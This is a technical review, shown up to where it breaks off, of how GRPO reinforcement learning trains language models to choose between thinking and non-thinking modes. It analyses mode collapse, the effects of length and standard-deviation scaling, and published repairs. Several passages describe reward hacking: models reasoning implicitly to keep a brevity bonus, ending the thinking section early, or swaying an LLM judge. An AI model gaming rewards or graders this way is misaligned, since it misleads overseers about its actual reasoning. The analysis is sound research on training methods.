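AdaptThink, AutoThink, ThinkSwitcher and the partway switch all trained on mathematics and mostly started from the same two small DeepSeek models, so their results are less independent than you would expect from the number of papers. Those starting models also reason at length on almost every question, which leaves plenty of reasoning to cut. A model that already answers easy questions briefly would gain less from this training.

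There are exceptions. Deng and colleagues included programming and trained models with up to 32 billion parameters, Jiang and colleagues included general conversation, and Lou and colleagues covered subjects from law to creative writing. But most of these methods depend on counting how often each mode succeeds on a question, which is easy only when a program can check the answer. For tasks such as creative writing, developers must substitute something like a learned reward model or labels from another model, and either can be wrong. Lou and colleagues chose labels partly because it is hard to measure how much worse a subjective answer is when the model does not think.

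Even in mathematics, checking answers automatically does not stop a model from collecting AdaptThink's bonus for implicit thinking. Tu and colleagues list this kind of reward hacking as a limitation of AutoThink.

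## Why one reward at the end gives the mode choice a poor signal

In plain GRPO, the only feedback on the mode token is the score of the finished response, hundreds or thousands of tokens later. A failed thinking response gets the same score whether thinking was the wrong choice or the model made an arithmetic error on the last line. Several things make this weak signal worse. A rollout group may contain only one mode, and a comparison based on a few responses is noisy. GRPO distorts the signal by dividing by response length and by the standard deviation of the rewards. The accuracy of each mode also changes while the model is learning to choose.

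### How an update moves the mode token

Let $p$ be the probability that the model chooses non-thinking on a given question, and let $\theta$ be the log-odds of that choice, so that $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. If $\theta$ rises by a small amount $\delta$, the log-probability of the non-thinking token rises by about $(1-p)\delta$, and that of the thinking token falls by about $p\delta$.

Let $R_n$ and $R_t$ be the average rewards of non-thinking and thinking responses, including any non-thinking bonus, and let $D=R_n-R_t$ be the lead of non-thinking. The overall average reward is $pR_n+(1-p)R_t$. A non-thinking response therefore has an average advantage of $(1-p)D$, and a thinking response has one of $-pD$. Multiplying each advantage by how often the mode occurs and by its effect on $\theta$ gives the expected push:

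$$p\,(1-p)D\,(1-p)+(1-p)\,(-pD)\,(-p)=p(1-p)D.$$

On average, then, the update favours the mode with the higher reward. Its strength depends on $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the modes are equally likely, 0.0475 when one has a 5% chance, and about 0.001 when one has a 0.1% chance. The group mean includes the response being scored, which shrinks the update slightly but doesn't change its direction. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the factor is $(G-1)/G$ for a group of $G$ responses, or 7/8 for a group of eight.

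### Groups that contain only one mode

If the model chooses non-thinking mode 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight responses ($0.95^8$) contain no non-thinking response, and another 28% contain exactly one.

| Chance of non-thinking | Groups of 8 with none | Groups of 16 with none |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 3% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% |

In a group with only one mode, every response has the same mode token. The advantages add up to zero, so their effects on the mode token cancel before any weighting by length. The model may learn to answer better in that mode, but it learns nothing about whether the other mode would have been better.

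Larger groups help slowly. At a 5% chance, it takes 59 responses to be 95% sure of including at least one non-thinking response.

Without a bonus, a group needs both right and wrong answers, as well as both modes, to give the mode choice a signal. Bay and Yearick used the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B, an older open model, on 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong.

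### A single lucky answer

When the rare mode appears in a group, it often appears only once. *AdaThinking-E* gives the example of a group of 16 responses in which 13 of the 15 thinking responses are right and the only non-thinking response is right. The accuracies are 86.7% and 100%, so a direct comparison favours non-thinking based on one answer.

GRPO never calculates an accuracy for each mode, but its advantages for this group also favor the non-thinking mode. The mean score is 14/16, or 0.875, so a right answer has an advantage of +0.125 and a wrong one has −0.875. The thinking responses include 13 right answers and 2 wrong ones, so their advantages add up to 13 × 0.125 − 2 × 0.875 = −0.125, while the single non-thinking response has +0.125.

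Suppose non-thinking is right only 60% of the time on this question. Then in 60% of groups like this one, the non-thinking response is right, and its advantage of 0.125 pushes the model towards the worse mode. In the other 40%, it is wrong and has an advantage of −0.8125, which is 6.5 times as large in magnitude. The average is 0.6 × 0.125 − 0.4 × 0.8125 = −0.25, so plain GRPO still moves towards thinking in the long run, even though most of its steps go in the wrong direction. A method that gave a fixed reward to whichever mode had the higher accuracy in the group would do worse, because it would choose non-thinking in 60% of these groups and so favour the wrong mode on average.

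*AdaThinking-E* treats the 15-to-1 split itself as evidence that thinking suits the question. That is reasonable if earlier training produced the preference by comparing the modes fairly, but the same split could come from a preference left over from fine-tuning or from a run of lucky answers.

Even a group split evenly between the modes is too small to show reliably which one does better on a question. If thinking is right 80% of the time and non-thinking 67%, it takes about 90 responses in each mode for the gap to be twice its standard error. *Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) trained a model to choose between modes using 600 steps, with 128 questions per step and eight responses per question. The training set had about 40,000 questions, so the model saw each one about twice and wrote about 15 responses to it across both modes. With so few responses per question, the model could only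 learn which mode to choose from features that many questions share.

Some methods also discard groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, which adds a bias. On a question that the model gets right 95% of the time, a right answer is 0.05 better than average. In the groups of eight that remain, a right answer's average advantage is 0.145. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this kind of bias without removing it.

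### Dividing by length

GRPO's published objective averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses. If $T$ tokens follow the mode token, every token in the response, including the mode token, gets a weight of $1/(T+1)$. Fang and colleagues point out that this makes the mode token a tiny part of the update, and a smaller part in long responses than in short ones. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) make a similar diagnosis in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*.

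The size of the effect follows from the same objective, though neither paper derives it in this form. Let $T_n$ and $T_t$ be the lengths of non-thinking and thinking responses, and assume for now that length doesn't vary within a mode. Dividing the two terms of the earlier sum by $T_n+1$ and $T_t+1$ gives

$$\text{expected push}=p(1-p)D\left[\frac{1-p}{T_n+1}+\frac{p}{T_t+1}\right].$$

If non-thinking responses have 400 tokens and thinking responses have 8,000, the bracket is close to 1/401 when the model nearly always thinks ($p$ close to 0) and close to 1/8,001 when it almost never does. For the same lead, the model therefore leaves the all-non-thinking state about 20 times more slowly than the all-thinking state. In either state, nearly all the information comes from the rare responses in the other mode. In the all-non-thinking state, those are the long responses, whose mode tokens have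 very little weight.

| Chance of non-thinking | Push per unit of lead, no length division | Push per unit of lead, with length division (millionths) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 24.5 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 113 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 327 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 11.6 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 1.5 |

The difference in length is often smaller in practice. After fine-tuning on both modes, Fang and colleagues' model wrote thinking responses about four to eight times as long as its non-thinking ones, depending on the test and the fine-tuning data. The slowdown would be by about the same factor.

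According to *AdaThinking-E*, short responses get more reward per token, and this biases training against reasoning. The formula supports only part of that explanation. The bracket is always positive, so the push has the same sign as $D$, and the better mode still gains on average. A short response gets more weight whether it is right or wrong. Dividing by length changes how quickly the model recovers from a mistake. If it drifts by chance to nearly all non-thinking, it will stay there much longer than it would at nearly all thinking.

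The sign can be wrong if length and correctness are correlated within a mode, and under GRPO they often are. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones in a small Qwen3 model trained with GRPO. *R²PO* (2026) measured an average of 212 tokens for right answers and 295 for wrong ones on 100 school problems from GSM8K. The division by length may contribute to this pattern. Liu and colleagues explain that it penalises each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one, so wrong answers can grow longer.

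To see the effect on the mode choice, suppose non-thinking is right 80% of the time, with right answers of 212 tokens and wrong ones of 295. Thinking is right 85% of the time, always takes 8,000 tokens, and is as likely as non-thinking. With no bonus, the average reward is 0.825, so a right answer has an advantage of +0.175 and a wrong one has −0.825. The average weighted advantages are

$$\text{non-thinking: }\frac{0.8\times0.175}{213}-\frac{0.2\times0.825}{296}\approx+0.000100,$$

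$$\text{thinking: }\frac{0.85\times0.175-0.15\times0.825}{8001}\approx+0.000003.$$

The update favours non-thinking mode even though that mode is five percentage points less accurate. Its right answers are shorter than its wrong ones, so they get more weight. If wrong answers were also longer in thinking mode, the update would boost thinking too, but by less, because its advantages are divided by lengths in the thousands instead of the hundreds.

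*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the length bias in plain GRPO as mild, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance. But that paper is about how long responses become. For the mode token, dividing each advantage by the length of its response removes this balance, because advantages that add up to zero no longer do so once they are divided by different lengths.

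DAPO, a variant of GRPO, averages over all the tokens in a group at once, so every mode token in the group has the same weight. This removes the distortion within a group but creates another between groups. Seven non-thinking responses and one thinking response contain about 10,800 tokens, while seven thinking responses and one non-thinking response contain about 56,400. Because DAPO divides by the group total, leaving the all-thinking state becomes about five times slower than leaving the all-non-thinking state.

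### When every answer is right

A non-thinking bonus is meant to be a small preference. Dividing by the standard deviation can turn it into a large one. Suppose all $G$ responses in a group are right, $k$ of them are non-thinking, and the bonus is $\varepsilon$. The rewards are $1+\varepsilon$ and 1, and their standard deviation is $\varepsilon\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. The advantages are then

$$A_{\text{non}}=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}},\qquad A_{\text{think}}=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

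The bonus cancels out, so a bonus of 0.0001 gives the same advantages as a bonus of 0.5, unless the program adds a large enough constant to the denominator. The next table uses groups of eight responses, four in each mode, and a bonus of 0.05.

| Group | Right, non-thinking | Right, thinking | Wrong, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thinking answer wrong, with division | +0.44 | +0.29 | −2.64 |
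| All right, with division | +1.00 | −1.00 | n/a |
| All right, mean subtracted only | +0.025 | −0.025 | n/a |

A correct chain of thought has an advantage of +0.29 if another response in the group fails, and −1.00 if none does. In the second case, the update makes every token in the chain less likely, including the reasoning that led to the right answer. Xu and colleagues identify this as a cause of collapse towards non-thinking. *EFRame* (2025) describes the general problem that secondary rewards, such as those for length, determine the advantages once all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong.

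Bay and Yearick prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the strength of a GRPO update depends only on how many responses are right and how many are wrong. The same algebra applies to any reward with two values. So when every response in a group is right, GRPO treats the non-thinking responses as it would normally treat right answers, and the thinking responses as it would normally treat wrong ones.

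Length penalties cause the same trouble. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) considers two wrong answers of different lengths, with a penalty that depends on length. Their advantages are +1 and −1 however small the penalty is, so a trivial difference in length pushes the model as hard as a large one. The paper also claims that the advantages grow without limit as the two lengths converge, but this contradicts its own result, since their size stays at 1 for any difference. In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65.

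On very easy questions this may do little harm, because the designers want the model to skip thinking there. It matters more on questions where thinking helps but all the answers in a group are sometimes right. Suppose thinking is right 95% of the time and each group has four responses in each mode. If we average over every combination of right and wrong answers and ignore length, GRPO that divides by the standard deviation favours non-thinking once its accuracy exceeds about 75% (20 points below thinking), however small the bonus. If GRPO subtracted the mean without dividing, it would favour non-thinking only when the accuracy gap was smaller than the bonus.

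### Accuracy that changes during training

So far we have treated $D$ as fixed, but training changes it. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO in non-thinking mode only, and their non-thinking answers became more accurate and longer.

Such gains can reverse which mode is better. In the experiment by Tu and colleagues described earlier, preventing thinking lowered a small model's accuracy by 12.7 points before training and by only 0.7 afterwards. If non-thinking had earned a five-point bonus, it would have trailed by 7.7 points before training and led by 4.3 after it.

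But a mode improves mainly through practice, and the model practises only the modes it chooses. In Fang and colleagues' set-up, each step produces 1,024 responses, of which 512 are non-thinking at an even split. If an early deficit cuts the chance of non-thinking to 1%, only about 10 responses per step are non-thinking, and the same amount of practice takes 50 times as many steps. Non-thinking may then never become accurate enough to be worth choosing. Fang and colleagues warn that if the mode choice changes too quickly, training merely sorts questions by how accurate the short answers were at the start.

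Thinking can disappear in the same way. If a bonus or a few lucky groups eliminate it early, the model no longer trains on long chains of thought, and dividing by length makes thinking slow to come back.

### Which mode should win

If a model starts out thinking about almost every question, the analysis predicts that it will keep doing so under plain GRPO, because its groups contain almost no answers without thinking to compare against. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they ran plain GRPO on such a model.

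If fine-tuning has made both modes common, which mode gains depends on the questions and on how the algorithm calculates advantages. When GRPO only subtracts the mean and the questions are hard, thinking should gain first because it starts with higher accuracy. Non-thinking can recover later if it improves before it becomes too rare. When GRPO also divides by the standard deviation and many questions are easy, non-thinking should gain even where it is clearly less accurate. Longer wrong answers also favor non-thinking. Under GRPO's length division, a collapse into non-thinking should also be harder to reverse than a collapse into thinking.

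These predictions assume that each question has its own log-odds. A real model uses the same weights for all questions, so an update that favours non-thinking on easy questions also affects hard ones. This allows the model to learn general rules about when to think, but also allows one mode to take over on all questions. The formulas leave out GRPO's limit on the size of an update and any penalty for moving away from the original model, and they assume plain gradient steps. Optimisers such as AdamW, which Fang and colleagues used, rescale the steps, so the factor of 20 compares gradients and doesn't predict a number of training steps.

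The derivation of the length effect also assumes fixed lengths, but a model can change them. Implicit thinking raises accuracy in non-thinking mode without losing the bonus, so $D$ increases. GRPO should therefore make implicit thinking more common wherever it improves the answers.

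## Training runs in which the choice collapsed, and the repairs tested

In two published experiments, plain GRPO turned a model with two working modes into one that answered nearly everything without thinking. Both teams proposed a cause and a repair, and a third team designed repairs for two of the suspected causes at once. A stable run after a repair doesn't prove that the proposed cause was right, because most repairs change several things and most teams trained each version only once.

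### Thinkless: a fixed weight on the mode token

Fang and colleagues first fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on two answers to each question, a long one from DeepSeek-R1 and a short one from a small mathematics model. After this stage, the model solved about 83% of MATH500 problems with thinking and 72% without.

In the reinforcement learning stage, a correct answer earned a reward of 1 in non-thinking mode and somewhat less in thinking mode, and a wrong answer earned −1. The algorithm subtracted the group's mean reward from each reward but didn't divide by the standard deviation. Under plain GRPO, the number of thinking responses fell within 120 steps to fewer than 10 of the 1,024 sampled at each step. The model chose non-thinking mode for both easy and hard questions.

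The repair, called decoupled GRPO, gives the mode token a fixed weight of 1/1,000, however long the response is. Plain GRPO would give it that weight only in a response of about 1,000 tokens. On MATH500, the fine-tuned model's non-thinking answers averaged about 1,000 tokens and its thinking answers more than 6,000. On such questions, the repair hardly changes the non-thinking token's weight and raises the thinking token's weight more than sixfold. It therefore removes the imbalance between the modes without making the mode token stronger overall, even though Fang and colleagues also blame the collapse on the mode token's overall weakness.

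With this change, the share of non-thinking responses fell at first because thinking was more accurate, then rose as training improved the short answers and the model learned which questions they could handle. Late in training, thinking responses became less accurate, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the harder questions left to that mode.

The early fall suggests that the reward favoured thinking at the start, yet plain GRPO moved the other way. Slow learning from thinking responses cannot fully explain this, because on its own it changes the speed of the shift but not its direction. Perhaps wrong non-thinking answers were longer than right ones and so counted for less, or the model drifted by chance and the thinking token had too little influence to reverse the drift. The comparison is still good evidence that the weighting matters, because the two versions differ in essentially nothing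 else, but there is only one training curve for each.

A much larger weight on the mode token can make a mode rare before it has had enough training to improve. Suppose non-thinking is right 50% of the time on some question and could reach 85% with practice, while thinking is right 80% of the time. With a large weight, a few updates make non-thinking very rare on that question, so it never reaches 85%. The trained model then merely picks the mode that was more accurate at the start. With a small weight, both modes stay in use while the answers improve.

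Fang and colleagues compared weights of 0.5 and 0.001. With 0.5, the mode token counts half as much as all the answer's tokens together, and questions with only correct non-thinking answers appeared earlier in training. This shows that the mode choice changed faster, but it doesn't show that the final model was worse.

The next table compares the original model, which always thinks, with the model after all the training.

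| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after | Thinking share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.5% | 84.2% | 1,919 | 624 | 13% |
| Minerva Algebra | 95.8% | 94.6% | 3,029 | 1,144 | 26% |
| MATH500 | 86.1% | 81.8% | 5,675 | 2,555 | 52% |
| AIME 2024 | 28.0% | 27.3% | 18,063 | 7,099 | 100% |

Fang and colleagues summarise the first three rows as a 50% to 90% cut in the use of thinking. On MATH500, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, with more than half of the drop occurring during fine-tuning. On AIME, the model still used thinking on every question, so the 61% reduction in tokens came entirely from shorter responses. A router built from a separate seven-billion-parameter model did better than Thinkless on GSM8K, with 85.9% accuracy and 563 tokens, but scored only 16.7% on AIME because it sent about half of those problems to the non-thinking model.

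### Stable Adaptive Thinking: shaping the advantage and the weights

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 600,000 examples of each mode, then made two changes to GRPO.

The first repair is for groups in which every response is right, where dividing by the standard deviation can give correct chains of thought an advantage of −1. Xu and colleagues compute advantages from correctness alone, without the non-thinking bonus, and then add a small constant to the advantages of correct non-thinking responses. If all eight responses are right, the thinking ones now have an advantage of zero and the non-thinking ones a small positive advantage. The model may still shift towards non-thinking, because the two mode tokens compete for probability, but the update no longer suppresses the reasoning itself.

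The second change makes the weight of a response's tokens depend less on its length. If response $i$ has $T_i$ tokens, each of them gets a weight proportional to

$$T_i^{-\beta},\qquad 0\le\beta\le 1.$$

At $\beta=1$ this behaves like GRPO, and at $\beta=0$ every token in the group has the same weight. Xu and colleagues chose 0.4, which gives a token in a 400-token answer about 3.3 times the weight of one in an 8,000-token answer, compared with 20 times at $\beta=1$. They also multiply the mode token's weight by 10.

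AdaptThink and Thinkless were trained from the same fine-tuned models. The table gives average changes over MATH500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, compared with a model fine-tuned only to think.

| Training | Accuracy, 1.5B | Tokens, 1.5B | Accuracy, 7B | Tokens, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on both modes only | −7.4 points | −32.5% | −11.3 points | −27.3% |
| Thinkless | −1.5 | −32.6% | −0.5 | −41.6% |
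| AdaptThink | +0.9 | −38.3% | 0.0 | −39.9% |
| Stable Adaptive Thinking | +3.7 | −40.6% | +3.6 | −43.9% |

The model that always thinks had no reinforcement learning, so some of the 3.7- and 3.6-point gains over it probably come from the extra training. The lead over AdaptThink, 2.8 points for the smaller model and 3.6 for the larger, is a fairer measure. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same method raised accuracy by about 3 points and cut tokens by 42%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions outside the training data, accuracy rose from 47.5% to 50.4% with half the tokens.

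The ablations support the two changes unequally. With the shaped advantage, responses grew longer early in training and accuracy on AIME 2024 was higher throughout. But response length ended at a similar level in both runs, so the run without shaping does not appear to have collapsed. The experiment therefore shows that shaping improves accuracy, but not that it prevents collapse. The collapse in Thinkless happened without any division by the standard deviation, so that division cannot be the only cause of collapse.

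The evidence for the length effect is better, because Xu and colleagues tried several values of $\beta$. Values near 1 led to more non-thinking and values near 0 to more thinking, as the length explanation predicts. They also varied the boost. Without it, the mix of modes hardly changed during training, which suggests that a diluted signal on the mode token leaves the choice untrained and doesn't by itself cause a collapse. With a boost above 10, the model assigned questions to thinking mode before it had learned to answer them directly. Fang and colleagues had warned about this failure.

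The model can still receive this bonus while reasoning at length. Xu and colleagues present one non-thinking answer to an AIME problem as an example of concise work, but it runs to 2,977 tokens and includes an early passage about whether a different way of writing the unknown would be easier. It was still much shorter than the thinking model's answer to the same problem, which took 22,383 tokens. The bonus did not create this behavior, since a 1.5B model restricted to non-thinking mode already averaged 10,751 tokens on AIME 2024 before reinforcement learning.

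### AdaThinking-E: rewarding uncertainty, then commitment

*AdaThinking-E* covers questions about images of documents, such as charts, forms and receipts, rather than mathematics. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a thinking and a non-thinking answer to each question, then applied GRPO, and the model soon stopped thinking altogether.

They attribute the collapse to the higher reward per token of short responses, but the model's starting point may matter as much. After fine-tuning on equal numbers of thinking and non-thinking answers, the model thought about only 9.2% of questions in ChartQA, a set of mostly simple questions about charts, and 10.4% in the harder OCR-Reasoning. If each response has a 10% chance of thinking, almost a fifth of groups of 16 contain no thinking response at all. A model that thinks this rarely at the start could lose the thinking mode even if response length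 had no effect.

The repair scores the mode token separately from the rest of the response, using the entropy of the choice. If $p$ is the probability of non-thinking, the entropy is

$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is 1 when the two modes are equally likely, 0.47 when one has a 90% chance, and 0 when the model is certain. Leaving out a term that discourages any other first token, the score is

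$$w\,\big[(1-a)H+a(1-H)\big].$$

The coefficient $a$ rises from 0.02 at the start of training to 0.5 after 40% of the steps and almost 1 at the end, so the score rewards indecision early on and commitment later. The weight $w$ lies between 1 and 2 and is larger for the mode that did better in the group, with two additional rules. When both modes do about equally well, $w$ is larger for thinking if their accuracy is low and for non-thinking otherwise. When both are highly accurate and the model already has a clear preference, $w$ is larger for the preferred mode, as in the example of the single lucky answer.

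An ablation changed the schedule and left the rest of the method alone.

| Entropy reward | ChartQA accuracy | ChartQA thinking | OCR-Reasoning accuracy | OCR-Reasoning thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 87.6% | 9.2% | 21.6% | 10.4% |
| For uncertainty throughout | 88.1% | 75.6% | 23.7% | 48.4% |
| For certainty throughout | 87.8% | 0.0% | 18.7% | 0.0% |
| For uncertainty, then certainty | 89.1% | 24.3% | 26.5% | 61.9% |

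Rewarding certainty from the start reproduced the collapse, and the schedule prevented it. Rewarding uncertainty throughout kept both modes in use, but the model used more reasoning on the easier questions than on the harder ones. These results are fairly direct evidence that early exploration matters. The method averages over all the tokens in a group, as DAPO does, so the collapse in the third row happened without GRPO's division by the length of each response, and collapse evidently has more than one cause.

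The two extra rules seem to matter less. Without them, the model used thinking on 39.9% of ChartQA questions and 83.4% of OCR-Reasoning questions, and its accuracy was 1.0 and 0.8 points lower, respectively. The rules reduced unnecessary thinking, but training was stable without them.

Forcing the trained model into each mode gives an idea of how much the choice helps. On OCR-Reasoning, the model scored 21.7% without thinking, 26.1% with thinking and 26.5% when it chose the mode itself. On ChartQA, the three scores were 88.4%, 88.5% and 89.1%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from saving tokens. A version based on Qwen3-VL-8B showed the same pattern.

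Under the late reward for certainty, confidently choosing the worse mode still earns at least half as much as confidently choosing the better one, because $w$ never falls below 1. In the run that rewarded certainty throughout, the model ended at this kind of solution, collecting the entropy reward on every question by never thinking.

### Length rewards that shrink the reasoning

Lee and colleagues studied a related failure in a model that always thinks. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics for 1,200 steps, with groups of 16 and various rewards for brevity. Some runs went well for several hundred steps before the chains of thought became too short to solve the problems.

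In the main comparison, a right answer with $T$ thinking tokens earned $1+0.3(1-T/8192)$. A wrong answer earned $-\beta(1-T/8192)$, where the coefficient $\beta$ is unrelated to the exponent above. The table gives results on MATH500, where the original model scored 88.8% with 5,553 tokens. The first row is for step 1,000 and the rest are for step 1,200.

| Reward | Length term for right answers | Length term for wrong answers | Accuracy | Tokens |
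|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | none | none | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| β = 0, first run | fixed bonus | none | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| β = 0, second run | fixed bonus | none | 59.6% | 591 |
| β = 0.01 | fixed bonus | very small | 65.8% | 901 |
| β = 0.05 | fixed bonus | small | 61.8% | 991 |
| β = 0.10 | fixed bonus | larger | 66.2% | 1,453 |
| Same penalty per token for all answers | penalty | penalty | 68.0% | 561 |
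| GRPO-LEAD | bonus | none, flat −1 | 55.8% | 1,005 |
| ACOER | adaptive bonus | none | 88.4% | 2,134 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that continuous length terms on wrong answers cause the collapse by penalising long wrong answers until the model stops reasoning. They found that penalties which apply only past a fixed threshold were stable. However, the formula used in the runs with $\beta$ above zero penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, which is the opposite of what this explanation requires. At $\beta=0.10$, a wrong answer with 1,000 thinking tokens loses 0.088 and one with 7,000 loses 0.015.

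The timing fits the formula better than it fits the explanation. The collapse began by step 600 at $\beta=0.01$, step 800 at 0.05 and step 1,000 at 0.10, so the larger penalty on short wrong answers may have slowed it. Each value had only one run, so the order could be chance. GRPO-LEAD is another counterexample to the explanation, since it gives every wrong answer the same −1 and still collapsed.

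All the collapsed runs in the table rewarded shorter correct answers. As with the non-thinking bonus, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies this reward when all 16 answers in a group are correct, which is common for a model this accurate. This reward is therefore at least as plausible a cause of the collapses as the penalty for wrong answers. Restricting length rewards to correct answers may help, but one of the two runs with $\beta=0$ still collapsed.

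ACOER, the method Lee and colleagues propose, also rewards only right answers, but adjusts the reward during training. It measures length against a moving average of recent right answers. It raises the bonus by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and cuts it by 5% at a time after accuracy drops by two points or more. The trained model used 62% fewer tokens than the original with nearly the same overall accuracy, although accuracy on the hardest level of MATH500 fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. Lee and colleagues did not repeat this run with another seed, so the result could have been due to luck, as it was in the first $\beta=0$ run.

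These rewards count only the tokens in the thinking part, so a model could lower its count by closing that part early and reasoning in its answer. Moving reasoning into the answer cannot fully explain ACOER's savings, because its total token count also fell sharply, but the reward would do nothing to prevent this.

### Rewarding the choice itself

A designer can also reward the model more directly for choosing the right mode. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Deep Reasoning*, prompted Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct for eight thinking and eight non-thinking responses to each question. If the accuracy of the non-thinking responses exceeded a threshold, a correct non-thinking answer received a reward of 1.5 and a correct thinking answer received 1. Otherwise the two rewards were swapped. A wrong answer always received −1.

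They also used a reward warm-up, gradually raising the reward for non-thinking answers from 1 to 1.5 to keep the non-thinking mode from dominating early. They say that short answers predominated at the start of training, but this is hard to reconcile with their test of the fine-tuned model, which used thinking mode on 92.9% of questions when the prompt did not specify a mode. They did not compare runs with and without the warm-up, so its effect is unknown.

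Another version added a separate loss on the first token, which pushes the model directly towards the mode the threshold indicates. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the share of responses that used thinking.

| Test | Thinking only, fine-tuned | Adaptive, first run | Adaptive, second run | With first-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 91.2% (100%) | 83.8% (22%) | 87.6% (38%) | 89.2% (39%) |
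| OlympiadBench | 76.1% (100%) | 67.5% (46%) | 73.1% (72%) | 74.6% (81%) |
| AIME, 100 older problems | 59.0% (100%) | 55.0% (70%) | 64.0% (88%) | 58.0% (76%) |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7% (100%) | 53.3% (100%) | 53.3% (100%) | 63.3% (100%) |

Wang and colleagues don't explain how the first two adaptive runs differ. On three of these four tests, the gap between those two runs is larger than the gap between the second run and the one with the added loss. The added loss may help, but its apparent effect could also be ordinary variation between runs.

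Wang and colleagues penalise long responses only in thinking mode, so a model that reasons at length in non-thinking mode avoids the penalty and can also earn the higher reward. A cap on the length of non-thinking answers would limit this. A language model also judges whether answers are correct, so the trained model may learn to write wrong answers that the judge accepts.

In *SAIL-RL*, Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained SAIL-VL2, an eight-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, to state whether a question needs reasoning before starting to think or answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro independently judged whether the question was complex and checked whether its judgment matched the model's. It also scored the reasoning for logic, factual support and consistency with the answer. The main part of the reward was the product of the scores for the choice of mode, the reasoning and the answer.

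Adding the reward for the choice of mode reduced the share of questions on which the model used thinking mode from 47.6% to 7.5% on OCRBench, which mainly tests reading text in images, while accuracy rose from 89.8% to 91.3%. On MathVision, which tests mathematics, the share rose from 90.4% to 99.8% and accuracy from 47.5% to 49.4%. The ablation shows that direct supervision can teach a model to distinguish reading tasks from mathematics. It is weaker evidence that a model can learn to distinguish easy from hard questions of the same kind, since the model used thinking mode on nearly every question in the reasoning tests.

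Multiplying the scores makes the supervision less dense than it first appears. If the model picks the right mode but answers incorrectly, the product is zero and the choice gets no credit. Adding the scores would give that credit, but Shu and colleagues measured 46.1% accuracy on MathVision with a sum and 49.4% with a product. They attribute the difference to reward hacking, in which a model makes up for a poor choice of mode with points from the other scores. That is possible, but lower accuracy alone doesn't show it, and they give no examples of such responses.

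The model may also be able to exploit the outside judge. The judge sees the model's explanation for its choice when deciding whether a question needs reasoning, so a persuasive explanation might influence the verdict. It also labels questions by type rather than by whether this particular model needs to reason about them. And a model can correctly state that a simple question needs no reasoning, leave the thinking section empty and still reason in the answer. Shu and colleagues replaced Gemini with two other judges and got similar accuracy, so the result is less likely to depend on one judge's quirks, though all three could share weaknesses.

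Extra rewards can also damage training when the model has no choice of mode to make. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K. They measured F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of all questions it answered correctly. Three basic rewards gave an F1 of 0.609. Adding five randomly drawn rewards cut it to 0.047, and adding rewards that had done well individually raised it to as much as 0.795. Ahmadi and colleagues ranked the individual rewards on the same test set, which probably inflates the best result, but not by enough to explain the gap between 0.047 and 0.795.

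### One run per setting

Most of these experiments give little evidence of how often a method collapses. Among the six studies of mode choice and length rewards, only Lee and colleagues identify a repeat of the same set-up with a different random seed, and the two runs ended almost 25 points apart. Xu and colleagues averaged their scores over 4 or 32 runs of each test, which reduces noise in the score of a finished model but doesn't show what a second training run would have produced. One reason for the lack of repeats is the compute required. Even with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, each of Lee and colleagues' runs took about 48 GPU-hours.

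None of the six studies trained a model with more than eight billion parameters. Four trained entirely or almost entirely on mathematics, and the other two used questions about images and documents. Larger models may start with more accurate non-thinking answers, which would change the reward gap and the amount of exploration needed.

One stable run per setting is weak evidence that a repair works. If a repaired method still collapsed in a third of runs, a single run would have a two-in-three chance of staying stable.

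## Released models: common tests and what developers disclose

Most of the training experiments described so far used small models, and each team picked its own tests and baselines. *HRBench*, published in May 2026, compares many methods on the same tests, using open models with up to 1.1 trillion parameters. The main evidence about the commercial models most people use is what their developers publish. Anthropic and OpenAI describe the controls in some detail, but not the reward used to train their models to use them.

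### Three ways to switch, on one model

*HRBench* tests three ways of choosing a mode, each without any training and after three kinds of training. Its developers used five tests: MATH500, AIME 2025, 198 questions from GPQA, and two sets of programming problems, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces. Without training, the methods work as follows:

- A prompt tells the model to leave the thinking part empty or brief for simple problems and to reason thoroughly on complex ones.
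- A router, which is the same model in non-thinking mode, reads the problem and picks full thinking, no thinking, or thinking within a budget of up to 4,096 tokens.
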